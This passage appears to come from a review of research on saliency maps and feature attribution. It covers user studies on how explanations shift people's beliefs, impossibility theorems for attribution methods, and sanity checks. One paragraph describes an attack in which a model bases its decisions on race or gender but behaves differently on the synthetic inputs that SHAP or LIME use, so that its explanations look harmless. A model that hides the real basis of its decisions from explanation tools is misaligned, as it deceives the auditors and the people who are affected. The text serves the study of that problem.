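The explanations made the crowd workers feel that they understood the model better. But they averaged only 2.66 correct answers out of eight, against 1.86 for random guessing. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. The moderated group did slightly better, averaging 2.85 correct answers.

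A drop in ratings after a bad test result is a sensible response to new information. The moderated group's drop after writing is better evidence of an illusion, because nobody had yet told these participants that they were wrong. The crowd workers' ratings barely changed at that stage. These workers had spent less time on the task and may not have tried hard enough to notice the gaps. The study doesn't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions, because everyone who took the test had already seen them.

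Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how they generalised from single cases. They scanned the colours for patterns and outliers. One looked for "global heuristics that always apply". Another soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then found a request that contradicted this. Such outliers led people to compare pairs of requests, or to copy a request and change one entry at a time, which is a real intervention on the model.

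Participants had more trouble deciding what to conclude. They remembered surprising cases as short rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed. Some assumed that a feature must always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. All six realised that features could interact, but they often misjudged how much, and some said they could not tell when an outlier was worth generalising from.

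Someone looking at saliency maps one photograph at a time faces the same difficulty, and probably has no tool for changing one feature at a time. After seeing a few maps with heat on the water, the viewer may conclude that the classifier relies on water without noticing that all of those photographs were also taken from far away.

### Beliefs about the model and beliefs about the world

An explanation can give people mistaken beliefs about the world as well as about the model. For example, water in an image may raise a classifier's boat score, but adding water to a real place does not make a boat appear there. The difference is obvious here, but it is easier to miss when a model predicts something like income.

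Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with a story about Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI system predicts that he earns less than £30,000. Their 93 participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary (an advanced degree), some are unrelated to it (an office plant), and some are more likely to result from it (a penthouse apartment).

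A control group heard nothing about AI, a second group learned what the system predicted, and a third also got an explanation for every factor. One explanation was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants then rated whether they would expect people with an office plant to earn more (a question about correlation) and whether they would recommend that Tom get one to raise his salary (a question about cause).

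People who had seen the explanations gave higher ratings for the recommendations than either of the other groups. Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who had only seen the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a high salary, not just about what is associated with one. However, recommendations about the degree and the choice between the public and private sectors did not differ significantly between the groups. Most people already thought these affect pay.

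In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn repeated the design but gave half the participants a note explaining that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that a factor associated with a higher salary need not cause it. The result from the first experiment recurred among people who didn't see the note. Among those who did, the explanations no longer raised the recommendations above the level for people who saw only a prediction.

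The note worked, at least right after people had read it, but it only corrects beliefs about the world. The explanations were accurate about the imaginary system, since owning an office plant would have changed its prediction. An explanation of a real model could also be wrong about the model, and a warning about correlations in the data would not help anyone notice that. The experiments also used sentences instead of pictures and a familiar topic. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on topics people know less about, but they did not test this.

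### How far a chart should move a belief

To say that people believe too much or too little, one needs a standard for how much they should believe. Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, take one from the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum. For two possible explanations A and B and some data $D$, causal support for A is

$$\text{cs}_A = \log\frac{\Pr(D \mid A)}{\Pr(D \mid B)} + \log\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}$$

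The first term measures how much better A predicts the data than B does. The second measures how much more plausible A was than B beforehand, and is zero if they were equally plausible. Their sum is the logarithm of the odds a perfectly consistent reasoner would give A over B after seeing the data.

Suppose a classifier misses 6 of 10 boats on land. Explanation A is that the lack of water causes misses, so that the classifier misses 60% of such boats. Explanation B is that water makes no difference and the classifier misses 30% of all boats. If both were equally plausible at first, causal support for A is 6 × log(0.6/0.3) + 4 × log(0.4/0.7), or about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. If the classifier misses 60 of 100, causal support is ten times as large and A is practically certain. (Real cases are harder because the rates are unknown. Kale and colleagues average over many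 possible values.)

The same formula applies to a saliency map. If a classifier that relies on water and one that doesn't are equally likely to produce the map, the first term is zero and the map should not change anyone's mind. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, viewers consider how likely they would be to draw the map themselves instead of how likely each kind of classifier is to produce it. This can give a very different answer.

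Kale and colleagues compared people with this standard in two experiments on medical data. In the first, 408 crowd workers saw how many people in a sample had received a treatment, carried a gene and caught a disease. They divided 100 votes between two explanations, one in which the treatment protects against the disease and one in which it doesn't. Some saw tables of numbers, others bar charts or grids of dots, and some could filter or regroup the data by clicking. In the second experiment, 519 workers judged whether the gene was a confounder, choosing among four explanations.

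In both experiments, people's votes moved much less than the data justified. The researchers measured this as a slope, where 1 means that people's log odds change as much as causal support does. The slopes were far below 1 for every type of display. With a slope of 0.3, someone who should be 87% sure of an explanation would say 64%. People gave too little weight to large samples in particular. They also responded more to evidence against an effect than to evidence for it, which may be partly reasonable, because one clear failure can rule out an explanation, while a success only makes it more likely.

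None of the charts reliably did better than the table of numbers. Filtering helped in the first experiment, but mainly because that display hid the relevant comparison until people clicked. Regrouping the bars did not help. Not knowing what to look for was only part of the problem. In the second experiment, 79% of the 284 people who gave a usable description of their method described a sound way to judge whether the gene affected the disease. Only 29% mentioned sample size.

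These people were too cautious, whereas the participants in the loan and salary studies were too easily convinced. One possible reason is that Kale and colleagues spelled out the competing explanations. A person looking at a heat map usually has to come up with the alternatives, and may stop at the first explanation that fits. The participants in the Kale study were crowd workers, and professional analysts might do better. Even after relaxing their planned rule, the researchers excluded about a quarter of their recruits because they failed an attention check.

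The formula may also not be the right standard for judging people's answers. In a blog post about the experiments, *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?*, Jessica Hullman asks whether people naturally reason about a fixed list of explanations, and how well they can turn their beliefs into probabilities that sum to 1. Some of the gap between people's answers and the formula's could come from that conversion. The fixed list also limits how useful the formula is to an analyst. In the boat example, the 87% assumes that either the lack of water causes the misses or water makes no difference and the classifier misses 30% of all boats. If the classifier misses boats on land because trailers hide part of the hull, the formula gives that explanation no probability unless someone adds it to the list.

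## Why a picture does not settle the cause: theoretical results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular attribution methods can give a feature the same score in two models that respond to it in opposite ways near an input. Such a score is not evidence for either model over the other by the standard of causal support.

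### The impossibility theorem

The theorem applies to methods that compare the input with a baseline, which stands for the absence of the input's features. The baseline may be a single input, such as a black image, or a collection, such as the training data. The methods must also satisfy completeness and linearity.

A method is complete if its scores for all the features add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline:

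$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $\Phi_j$ the score for feature $j$, and $X$ an input drawn from the baseline. If a classifier gives a photograph 0.9 for "boat" and the baseline, a black image, 0.1, the pixel scores must add up to 0.8.

Some models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so that $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. A method is linear if, for any such model, it gives feature $j$ the score it would give if $f_j$ were the whole model.

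SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them under mild conditions. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the derivative for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by how far the feature moved. People use such scores to judge what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

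Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about how the output responds when a feature moves a short distance from its present value, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. They look at the attribution and choose one, perhaps with the help of a coin. Let $h$ be the probability that they choose the second hypothesis after seeing a given attribution. Then

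$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \left[1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\right], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f, x))$$

where $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that fit the first hypothesis and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that fit the second. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over all those models, so both numbers describe the worst case. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the second hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. For any such guesser the two add up to 1, and a useful test has to do better.

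The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the short range that the hypotheses are about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to contain some that behave as each hypothesis describes near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Most neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method and every way of reading its scores,

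$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

No test based on such an attribution can therefore be guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof is to fix a model's behaviour near the input and change the model elsewhere to give the feature any desired score. Doing this for both hypotheses produces two models with the same score, so the user cannot tell them apart by that score.

### A worked example

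Models with a single feature $t$ are enough to see how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A is $f(t) = t$. Model B climbs steeply to a peak at $t = 0.5$ and then descends. Models C and D also change direction at 0.5:

| Model | Output up to t = 0.5 | Output after t = 0.5 | Attribution | Slope near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t | t | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4t | 3 − 2t | 1 | −2 |
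| C | 2t | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2t | 2 − 2t | 0 | −2 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Integrated Gradients gets the same result for B by averaging the slope, which is 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly larger $t$ would raise or lower the output. They see an attribution of 1 and answer "lower" with probability $q$. They are then right about B with probability $q$ and about A with probability $1 - q$, so the two probabilities add up to 1 whatever $q$ is. Model D is a reason for caution about the reading in the cancer study, because its attribution is zero although its output falls by 2 for every unit of $t$.

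The attribution of 1 does correctly give how much the output would drop if $t$ went from 1 to 0, which may be closer to what people want to know about the water under a boat. But with more than one feature, an attribution can fail to give this drop. For example, one classifier might output 1 only if a photograph contains both a hull and water, and another might output 1 if it contains either. SHAP averages what each feature adds to the output over every order in which the features could be added. For a photograph with both features and a baseline with neither, it gives the hull and the water 0.5 each under both classifiers. But removing the water would take the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and leave the second's unchanged.

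### Where the theorem stops

The theorem describes the worst case, and a model that bends like B may be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also averaged over the curves $ax^n - x$, a family too simple for the theorem to cover. If $a$ is drawn at random from a bell curve and the baseline is suitable, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at the input for at least a quarter of the curves.

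This problem does not arise for linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not arise for very small changes if one uses the derivative at the input, which is 1 for A and −2 for B. For a small enough change, a test based on the derivative can have perfect sensitivity and specificity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even at this task, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input. Some gradient maps would not help either. The map of Simonyan and colleagues drops the sign, so B would look twice as important as A, and the map would not show that B's output falls.

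Whether a derivative at one input tells the user anything about other inputs depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was possible before. If the model could be any smooth function, a derivative at one point is not informative, because a tiny change to the function near that point can give it any slope there without changing its predictions on a list of other inputs. The derivative becomes informative if the user knows that the function's slope is limited and can't change too quickly. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, unless the number of levels is limited.

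The findings that explanations are uninformative also hold for any finite number of explanations, so looking at more of them would not help. Günther and colleagues proved these results for tabular data and left images to future work. Their standard for an informative explanation is also low, since an explanation can meet it by ruling out some behaviour without answering the user's question. Still, the results suggest that users need to know something about how simple a model is before they look at the map, and that they can't learn this from the map alone.

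A more direct approach is to change the feature repeatedly and run the model each time. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$. Suppose a user tries $n$ random values within a range $\delta$ and wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

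For a single pixel, with a range of 5%, an effect of 1% and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The ten pixels of a small watermark may matter only in combination, and for these Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of runs at roughly 20,000. The water in a photograph covers thousands of pixels, so testing combinations is infeasible, and an experimenter would have to change the water as a whole.

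### Experiments on eight datasets

Ordinary training might still produce models for which attributions work well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and shellfish) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten.

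Bilodeau and colleagues then tried to tell from the attributions alone whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tables, three methods that use the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which would make the slope at one point a better guide to what happens nearby.

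The image results are less damaging to saliency maps than they look, because few people use a map to learn about a single pixel. A map that is useless for that might still identify a region whose removal would change the model's answer. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test groups.

### Pictures unlike the training data

Masking methods such as RISE run the model on altered photographs. Bilodeau and colleagues note that these methods have often done better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients in practice, though nobody had worked out mathematically when they are reliable. But a photograph with large dark patches is unlike the usual training data. If the boat score drops when the water is darkened, the missing water may be the cause, but the patch itself or its edges may also have lowered the score.

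Günther and colleagues give an exact example in which two features always have equal values in the real data. SHAP replaces one feature at a time with values from other examples, so it also runs the model on inputs where the two features differ. Changing the model's output on those inputs could change the SHAP scores without changing any prediction on real data. For the simple class of models in this example, the scores give no information about predictions on real data.

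People can exploit this gap. In an attack published by Slack and colleagues in 2019, a model bases its decisions about real people on race or gender but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME creates. The explanation then attributes the decisions to a harmless feature. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, built ten such models from data on credit and crime and tested whether common quality checks would score the true explanation above the false one. A check that alters the supposedly important features failed for three of the ten models, and one that alters the supposedly unimportant features failed for seven.

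The paper's own check, AXE, uses only real data. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar in those features, and measures how well the model's outputs for these cases predict its output for the case in question. AXE preferred the true explanation for all ten models. But because it never changes an input to see how the output responds, it can give a high score to a feature that merely accompanies the cause. For the invented classifier that ignores water, someone who knew only whether each photograph contained water could predict the classifier's answer 90% of the time. AXE would rank the boat above the water, but it would give the water a high score too. The experiments also used only tabular data, so they don't show how often masking misleads on ordinary photographs.

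### Where, but not what

Even a map that marks the right region does not show which property of the region matters to the network. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for networks that read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. A heat map that highlights the T-wave, a bump late in each heartbeat, could mean that the network responds to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it. A doctor would draw different conclusions from each. Arends and colleagues propose a scale of explanations from 0 to 5 and put heat maps at level 1, because the maps show only a location. Level 2 requires showing how a change to the trace would alter the prediction.

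Heat maps of photographs have the same problem. Heat on a hull might mean that the classifier is responding to its colour, its outline, the texture of the wood or the presence of a boat. Heat on the water might mean that it is responding to the colour blue, the ripples or the horizon. The copyright tag experiment showed more than its heat map did, because moving the tag onto a car changed the classifier's answer. But the tag's letters, contrast and position in the corner all moved with it, and any of these could have caused the change. Separating them would require an edit that changed one property and kept the rest the same.

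A map also doesn't show what role a region plays. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the right answer but still receive importance from many attribution methods. For example, suppose a model measures the brightness of a hull on hazy days. The measured brightness is the true brightness plus the haze, so a good model measures the haze from the sky and subtracts it. A map that highlights the sky is then correct, because the sky affects the output, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the sky is evidence for or against a boat.

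Features that matter only in combination are also hard to display. Arends and colleagues mention a raised segment in certain parts of the trace that is harmless alone but can indicate a blocked blood supply when it appears alongside other changes. A heat map can highlight all these places without showing that the diagnosis depends on the combination.

### Different models with the same map

At a minimum, a saliency map should depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, block by block from the output back to the input, and redrew the map after each step. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

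The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same map even after the network had lost everything it had learned. With Integrated Gradients, the plus and minus signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks had become random. The method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the outlines of the picture show through even if the gradient is noise.

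Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may think it is why the model answered "bird", though a network with random weights could have produced much the same picture.

Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that maps from methods that leave the gradient unmodified change when the network's weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these tasks, guided backpropagation also passed, highlighting whichever object determined the label. Its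 earlier failures may have been partly due to the images, because most plausible maps of a photograph with one main object will highlight that object.

In 2026, Arends and colleagues repeated the weight test with 12 methods on a network that detects an irregular heartbeat. All the maps soon changed, but those from three methods, including the plain gradient, still somewhat resembled the originals even after every layer had become random.

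The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method, but passing is far from sufficient. SHAP passes because its scores change when a model's weights are randomised, but its scores are identical for the two classifiers that combine hull and water in different ways.

### Equally accurate models that work differently

Different networks can perform equally well on the same task, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks on tables and small images. Within each group, they varied only one source of chance, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. They found that similarly accurate networks could have different maps even when they gave the same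 answer for the same input. Changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement between maps on the tables, but the choice of source mattered less on the images.

Arends and colleagues saw this too when they trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses. The correlation between the maps of retrained networks averaged about 0.5 and ranged from 0.29 to 0.82, depending on the method. The networks may have learned to use different parts of the trace, or the methods may be unstable. Apicella and colleagues similarly note that their comparisons do not support causal claims about the networks' internal workings.

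Some disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider a lender whose data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Two training runs can produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change between runs, so it isn't stable. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation, and had a computer check the proof. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up.

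They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order is arbitrary. The average suits someone who wants to know which features are useful for predicting loan defaults, but it may not describe the model a bank uses. In the boat example, a map from one network could at most support a belief about that network, because training again on the same photographs might produce a network that relies more on the hull.

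Looking inside the network does not automatically remove the ambiguity. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that translates from English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". In their imaginary training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One unit in the network switches on whenever the translation is masculine. It might represent doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men, which would not. Because the two always occur together in the training data, telling them apart requires a new sentence, such as one about a man who is not a doctor. Similarly, if every boat in a collection of photographs is on water, maps of those photographs cannot separate the effect of the boat from that of the water, however many there are, and a photograph of a boat on land is needed.

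## Testing a belief by asking people to predict the model

Someone who knows why a classifier labels an image "boat" should be able to predict how it will label a picture of a boat on land. Researchers can therefore test people's beliefs about a model by showing them explanations and then asking them to predict its behaviour. People may be asked to predict the model's output on a new input, which is called forward simulation, or how the output would change if the input were changed in a stated way, which is called counterfactual prediction.

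The result depends heavily on which inputs the test uses. One of the invented classifiers ignores water, but a person who thinks it relies on water will still predict 90% of its answers correctly on the original collection. If the test consisted only of boats on land and water without boats, the same person would get every prediction wrong. They would also wrongly predict that removing the water from under a boat changes the classifier's answer. A good score therefore supports a belief only if people with rival beliefs would have scored worse.

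### Predicting the answer to a new photograph

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used forward simulation with a network that detects objects in photographs. In a typical trial, a participant saw 12 example photographs. The network had correctly found a horse in six, missed a horse in three, and reported a horse that wasn't there in three. The participant then saw a new photograph, wrote down two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to, and predicted whether it would report a horse. Half of the 64 participants also saw a saliency map next to each example, but nobody saw one for the new photograph.

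Each participant made 14 predictions, seven about horses and seven about cats. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without maps 55.1%. The difference, less than one extra correct answer per person, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Chance accuracy of 50% is a poor baseline here, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs and a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this proportion. They seem mostly to have expected the network to be right, predicting a correct answer in 67.3% of cases although it was correct in only 42.9%. Across all groups, 79.4% of predictions were right when the network had correctly found the animal, compared with 46.9% for its false alarms and 36.7% for its misses. This fits the idea that people project their own judgement onto a classifier.

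If a model is accurate, participants can appear to understand it just by naming what they see. To separate recognising what is in an image from predicting the model, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a bird classifier, scores each answer twice. One score counts how often people pick the bird's true class, and the other how often they pick the class the model predicted, even if the model was wrong.

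The maps in the horse and cat experiment had a much larger effect on what people wrote than on how well they predicted the network. With maps, 83.9% of the features people named were on or near the animal, such as a horse's legs or outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often named the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues counted these features but did not mark them right or wrong, since nobody knew which ones the network relied on. The maps changed people's beliefs, but the small gain in prediction is weak evidence that the new beliefs were better.

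Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants and separated learning from testing. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. They hid the maps during the test because a map's pattern can reveal the model's answer, as the positions of highlighted words partly did in Jacovi and Goldberg's film reviews.

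One comparison group saw no maps at all. Another saw maps of eye-catching regions, which a program had produced without using the model, in case any map at all made people pay more attention. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the third round for these groups and for two of the six methods tested:

| Task | No maps | Maps unrelated to the model | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
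| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

Maps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the researchers had used biased training photographs to make the model rely on the background. A viewer who sees the map highlight the snow instead of the animal has most of the information needed to predict the model's answer. Maps from some methods also helped with the leaves, which participants could not have told apart by shape. None of the six methods significantly improved predictions about the foxes, where the model was wrong on half of the photographs shown.

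Colin and colleagues suspect the fox maps failed because they show where to look but not what matters there. The team measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when these regions were more alike. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether people could predict when a classifier fails. The 166 participants saw three photographs from a class, each with its saliency map. They then estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class and judged which of six further photographs it would get right. Nearly all said they understood how to use the maps. With Grad-CAM maps, their accuracy estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, and 37% of their judgements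 about single photographs were wrong. People with LIME maps did slightly but significantly worse on both tasks, and those with guided backpropagation maps did significantly worse only at estimating accuracy.

The experiment had no group without maps, so it can rank the methods but can't show that any of them helped. An error rate of 37% is also hard to judge by itself, because someone who marked every photograph as correctly classified would be wrong only as often as the classifier. Participants did not notice the differences between methods, and their trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three. Automated quality scores were also a poor guide, since guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven that Kares and colleagues computed, but people predicted best with Grad-CAM.

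### Predicting the effect of a change

*Feature Visualization* argued that feature visualisations isolate what causes a unit to activate. If so, people who see them should be able to predict how the unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on units of InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers had often studied with feature visualisations.

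In each trial, a participant sees nine reference images for one unit, such as nine feature visualisations. Next to them are a photograph that strongly activates the unit and two copies of that photograph, each with a square covering a different part. The researchers placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least. The participant has to pick the copy that activates the unit more. If the references all seem to show dogs' heads, for example, they should pick the copy in which the head is visible. A participant who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average.

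In all, 323 crowd workers took part, and the main analysis used 50 people for each kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit, a mixture of these and feature visualisations, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Feature visualisations helped a little compared with no references, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Two of the researchers also took the test. They knew the task well and were certainly trying, but they scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

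The group without references scored above chance although its members knew nothing about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for strategies that could explain this. Picking the copy in which the photograph's main object is less hidden is right 63% of the time, and so is picking the copy in which the square covers a more uniform area, such as blue sky. Someone who wrongly believed that every unit responds to the main object would therefore score within about 4 points of the people who had seen feature visualisations. Without the control group, a reader might have taken all 17 points by which those people beat chance as evidence of causal understanding.

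Accuracy varied widely between units. People did well on a few, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but were close to chance on many others. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. A square of fixed size may cover only part of the relevant feature, or cover something else along with it, so a person with the right belief about a unit could still give the wrong answer.

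*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) later repeated the task with other networks, using two older designs and a newer one, the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The feature visualisations from the earlier experiment did not significantly improve on the control condition, and people found the transformer's units hardest to interpret.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used an easier forward simulation task on nine networks. More than 1,900 people decided which of two different photographs activated a unit more strongly. When given photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time. Feature visualisations helped less for every network. Newer networks and those trained on more data were no easier to interpret.

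Those test photographs were among the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet, a large public collection. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the choice slightly harder by using photographs with somewhat less extreme activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. The participants had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images but knew much less about how it responds to ordinary ones.

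A person may also predict badly because the explanation omits the relevant information. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included a kind of map that should have ruled this out, at least for one of their tasks. Their 43 participants had experience of machine learning. In the first task, they chose between two models meant to detect buses and trains, mostly by judging which was more likely to be right about a given photograph. One model had learned from wrongly labelled photographs to detect cars, vans and trucks instead. In the second task, counterfactual prediction, they saw a photograph, the classifier's answer and a copy of the photograph with a large area blurred, and predicted whether the blur would change the answer.

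Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested an "oracle" map, which they drew by simple rules to reveal as much as possible. In the first task, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the right choice. In the second, the oracle highlighted a vehicle or a rectangle if the classifier had detected a bus or train, and random spots if it had not. All participants first studied 32 examples. Some saw maps only with these examples, and others also during the test:

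| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the groups with maps differed significantly from the group without. But with only about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. More surprisingly, people shown the oracle map still chose the wrong model about a quarter of the time, even though the map contained the answer.

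Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models. In the first task, 41.7% of those with the oracle mentioned the mistakes with cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. In the blur task, the maps seem to have distracted people. When the classifier had found no bus or train, blurring did not change its output. Of the participants without maps, 83.3% noticed this, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. One participant with Grad-CAM maps wrote instead that the classifier "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

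People can do much better when the explanation shows the effects of changes directly. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched each photograph for small regions that were enough for a confident classification. They then removed one patch at a time from these regions and displayed the results as a branching diagram, with the classifier's confidence next to each version. Sixty students saw either such a diagram or an ordinary saliency map, and judged which of two partly covered photographs the classifier would score higher. Students with the diagram answered 8.6 of ten questions correctly on average, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 for students with the two kinds of saliency map.

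The diagrams show the results of interventions on the same photograph the questions ask about. Clicking on an answer highlighted the parts of the diagram that overlapped with it, and scores were significantly lower without this feature. Participants may therefore have worked out each answer from similar cases without forming any general belief about the classifier. Shitole and colleagues did not test whether the diagrams helped people predict the classifier's response to other photographs.

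### Good predictions and wrong explanations

When people predict a real network's behaviour badly, it is often unclear whether the map or their reading of it is at fault. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating both the AI and its explanations. Their 200 participants saw curves that a supposed AI had sorted into Class A and Class B. Each curve was a random zigzag of 200 points to which the researchers had added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, 30 points long and placed anywhere along the curve.

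The zigzag had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed help finding the peak or valley that mattered. A heat map marked the region that the AI had supposedly used. The map did not show which class the AI had chosen, so participants still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. People don't have expectations about such curves as they do about horses, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

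The researchers divided participants into four groups and varied how accurate the heat maps were. In one group, the marked region matched the true one exactly, before some random noise that all the groups' maps contained. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped with the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. The maps otherwise looked alike. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback. Finally, they described the pattern that they thought the AI used:

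| Overlap with the true region | People | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern | Named no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
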